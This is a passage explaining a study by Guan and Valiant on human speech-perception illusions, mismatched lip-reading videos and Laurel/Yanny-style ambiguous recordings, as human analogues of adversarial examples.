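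The error rate rose by more than 10% for 23 of the sentences. Guan and Valiant report this as 11.5% of 200 sampled sentences, but elsewhere they give the sample size as 300, which would make it 7.7%. Either figure is a minimum, since they made no videos for most of the sampled sentences.

This experiment partly avoids the dispute over correct labels, because the recording still contains the original word. Participants had to report what they heard or what the speaker said, and the recording is a reasonable standard for that, even though someone could object that a clip with one word in the sound and another on the lips has no single correct answer.

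The changes aren't small, however. Guan and Valiant stress that their videos are not strictly the human equivalent of adversarial examples, because a mismatched video is not extremely close to anything people normally encounter. The 17% is the share of words on which one kind of illusion works, and it doesn't measure how many words have an error within a small perturbation budget.

Guan and Valiant also looked for recordings like the one that some people heard as "Laurel" and others as "Yanny" in 2018. A computer picked the 50 words, out of 5,000, whose mix of high and low frequencies was most like that of "Laurel". The researchers listened to altered versions of these and tested the five most promising on 15 people. All five divided the listeners. With one version of "worlds", five people heard "worlds", four heard something like "yikes" and six heard "nights" or "lights". The famous recording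 therefore isn't unique, but this test can't show how common such recordings are, because the researchers chose the five that seemed likely to work. They doubt that most words could be altered in this way.
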